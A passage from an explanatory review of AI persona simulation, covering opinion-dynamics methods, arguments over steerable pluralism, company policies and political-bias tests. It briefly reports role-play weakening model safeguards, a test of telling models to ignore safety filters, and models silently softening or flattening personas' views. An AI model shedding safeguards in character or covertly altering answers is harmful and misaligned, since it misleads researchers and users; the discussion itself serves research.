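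Spectrum-tuned models generally do worse than instruction-tuned models on standard tests, performing about as well as base models. They also often miss exact requirements, such as answering in five words. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that developers may need separate models for chat and for simulation.

### Keeping the belief outside the model

In most simulated discussions, the language model both expresses an agent's opinion and revises it, which gives the model's own default many chances to take over. Akbar, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents*, store the opinion in a separate program. When an agent speaks, a language model turns the stored number into a statement. Another model call rates from 0 to 1 how strongly the statement supports the claim under discussion, and a formula updates the listeners' beliefs:

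$$\alpha\leftarrow\alpha_0+\gamma(\alpha-\alpha_0)+e,\qquad \beta\leftarrow\beta_0+\gamma(\beta-\beta_0)+(1-e)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are running tallies of evidence for and against the claim, and the agent's belief is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. The starting tallies, $\alpha_0$ and $\beta_0$, add up to the agent's stubbornness, $\kappa$. The rating of the latest statement is $e$, and $\gamma$, set to 0.7, gradually reduces the weight of older evidence.

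Suppose an agent starts with a belief of 0.1 and hears a statement rated 0.9. Its belief rises to 0.5 if $\kappa=1$, but only to 0.15 if $\kappa=16$. If the agent hears only such statements, its belief eventually settles at about 0.72 with $\kappa=1$ and 0.24 with $\kappa=16$. Because the starting tallies never fade, a stubborn dissenter can respond to arguments without adopting the majority's view.

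In experiments with groups of 20 agents on four language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, disagreement persisted when there were stubborn agents at both extremes. Final beliefs in these groups closely matched the predictions of the Friedkin–Johnsen model (R² between 0.93 and 0.99). On all four language models, agents that were meant to be more stubborn behaved more stubbornly.

The language models still distorted what the agents heard. In groups of very pliable agents whose opinions initially averaged 0.50, the consensus ended at 0.50 with GPT-5.4 and 0.44 with GPT-5.4-mini, but at 0.15 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.01 with Llama 4 Scout. Small errors in expressing or rating each statement had accumulated, though researchers can at least see this drift because the program logs every belief.

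The method needs two model calls for each statement, and the experiment covered only one topic, which the researchers invented so that the models would have no strong view of it. A real topic on which a model softens one side would be a harder test. The user also sets how stubborn each participant is, so the survival of dissent is an assumption of the simulation rather than a finding. Records of how much real people change their views in discussions could supply realistic values for stubbornness.

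Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) found in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models* that political perspective corresponds to directions in a model's internal activity. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) reports that alignment training left the partisan structure inside one model intact. If this is true of other models, an assistant that sounds neutral may still have much of what it needs to portray a partisan. These findings describe how models work and don't yet provide a tested remedy for unfaithful personas.

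### Why allow more steering?

The main argument for wider steerability is that a group includes its unusual members. A simulation that omits Republicans who want stricter gun laws misrepresents Republicans, and anyone who uses it to plan a policy or a campaign will underestimate the potential for agreement. Moon and colleagues also hope to represent people whom ordinary studies seldom reach, such as those who are homeless or in prison.

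Research on prejudice and misinformation needs faithful portrayals of people with objectionable views. If a charity tests a message against prejudice on simulated people whom the model has already made more tolerant, the message could look effective when the tolerance came mostly from the model, or useless because the simulated people already agreed with it. Fiction needs such portrayals too, since a novel about a persuasive demagogue doesn't work if the character is unconvincing.

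A broader argument comes from work on pluralism. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several ways for a model to serve people who disagree. The model could present the whole range of reasonable answers, reproduce the distribution of views in a population, or take on the perspective a user requests, which is called steerable pluralism. By the standard of steerable pluralism, a model that writes well for typical conservatives but badly for unusual ones treats its users unequally, even if it treats the left and the right alike.

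Better simulations can also harm the people they represent. Hu and colleagues warn that replacing human participants with simulations could deprive marginalised communities of a say in decisions that affect them. The risk grows as simulations become convincing enough that organisations stop asking real people.

### Why limit it?

Faithful, varied personas are useful to survey researchers, but also to campaigns that want to fake public support, since both need many voices that don't repeat one another. Models that keep giving the same reason simulate people poorly, but their output is easier to recognise as fake. Kang and colleagues therefore rule out using their work to generate persuasive content, simulate real individuals or influence political outcomes.

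Role-play can also weaken a model's safeguards, so that in character it provides harmful content it would otherwise withhold. In some experiments, portrayal improved while safety declined. For example, the method Jun and colleagues used to improve the portrayal of villains also produced more unsafe lines.

Another objection is that a model that attributes offensive statements to a group can spread a false picture of that group. In Huang and Lee's study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 greatly overstated the vaccine scepticism of the people it simulated, so a reader of its answers would form an unfairly low opinion of them.

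This objection has more force when the model supplies the offensive view than when the user does. If a prompt describes a man who thinks wives should obey their husbands, giving him that opinion implies nothing about other men. If the prompt specifies only that he is a young man, the model has to supply his views. In a survey simulation, it should then produce the opinion about as often as real young men hold it. Banning the opinion would make the group look too tolerant, while giving it to every young man would malign them. Lutz and colleagues found similar flattening in descriptions that weren't openly hostile, such as those that focused on resilience for Black personas and on faith for Middle Eastern ones.

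Making a model less cautious doesn't necessarily make its portrayals more faithful. Debevc and colleagues found that telling models to ignore safety filters didn't reliably improve the political personas they tested. Developers can therefore improve personas without simply removing safeguards.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

Both companies have published rules that allow one-sided writing. OpenAI makes an objective point of view the default in the 2025 editions of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. But if a user asks for a perspective from a particular part of the political spectrum, the model should present it instead of refusing or trying to change the user's mind. OpenAI permits general political persuasion but prohibits manipulation that exploits the characteristics of a particular person or demographic group.

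Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, applies its honesty rules only to sincere statements, so persuasive essays and role-play that a user has set up don't count as lies. Anthropic wants Claude to make the strongest case for positions it doesn't hold, in terms their supporters would recognise. By default, Claude should keep its own opinions on divisive political issues to itself.

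OpenAI's and Anthropic's political-bias evaluations test only part of this. OpenAI (2025), in *Defining and Evaluating Political Bias in LLMs*, used about 500 prompts with different political slants and looked for problems such as one-sided coverage, unjustified refusals and political opinions presented as the model's own. Anthropic (2025), in *Measuring Political Bias in Claude*, gave models pairs of requests for the same task from opposing political perspectives and compared the quality of the two answers.

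Paired requests, one for each party, can show when a model writes a vigorous essay for one and a reluctant essay for the other. They miss softening that affects both sides equally. Standard pairs also leave out incongruous personas such as a liberal hawk, so a developer could add both congruous and incongruous personas to the same requests.

### Can a model separate portrayal from harm?

The simplest test is to remove the character and ask what the remaining text would let a reader do. Unlike an opinion, working instructions for a weapon would let a reader cause harm no matter which character recites them. The test gives clear answers for only some typical requests.

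| Request | Harm without the character | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| A survey answer from a man who thinks wives should obey | Almost none | Answer in character |
| A racist character's speech in a novel | Some, if a reader reposts it as propaganda | Write the scene |
| An extremist character explains how to build a bomb | Serious | Keep the character but leave out the instructions |
| One speech by a fierce opponent of immigration | Depends on its use | Write the speech |
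| 500 posts from invented local voters, for a real election | Deception on a large scale | Decline |

Survey answers are the easiest output to allow, because choosing "strongly agree" gives nobody a new ability, while instructions are the easiest to exclude. Tang and colleagues trained a model to adjust its caution to the situation, which suggests that excluding instructions is feasible.

Persuasion is harder, because the harm depends on facts outside the text. The same speech against immigration could be written for a debating class, a play or a network of fake accounts. The request is the only information the model has, and the user may lie about its purpose. Someone who wants 500 deceptive posts can also ask for them one at a time. The company running the model can look for such patterns across many requests, and websites can act against fake accounts. These controls are likely to catch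 more abuse than a ban on fierce speeches. Neither the company nor the websites can easily monitor a model that someone runs on their own computer.

Broad controls inside the model also tend to suppress objectionable opinions along with harmful advice. When Lu and colleagues steered models toward the Assistant persona, an eco-extremist persona stopped recommending sabotage, which may have prevented harm. But the same steering replaced a sexist persona's opinion with one that persona wouldn't hold, which would ruin a study of sexism.

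Developers could test for this by giving the same objectionable persona two requests, one for an opinion and one for help with a harmful act. A model that distinguishes the two well would express the opinion faithfully and refuse to help with the act. The test should score faithfulness and safety separately, because a model could appear perfectly safe by refusing everything or perfectly faithful by complying with everything.

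When a model withholds something, it should say so. A researcher can then count refusals and report a range of possible results, and a novelist can write the missing lines. If the model softens a character's answer without saying so, the answer looks like a successful portrayal, and the user has no reason to correct it.
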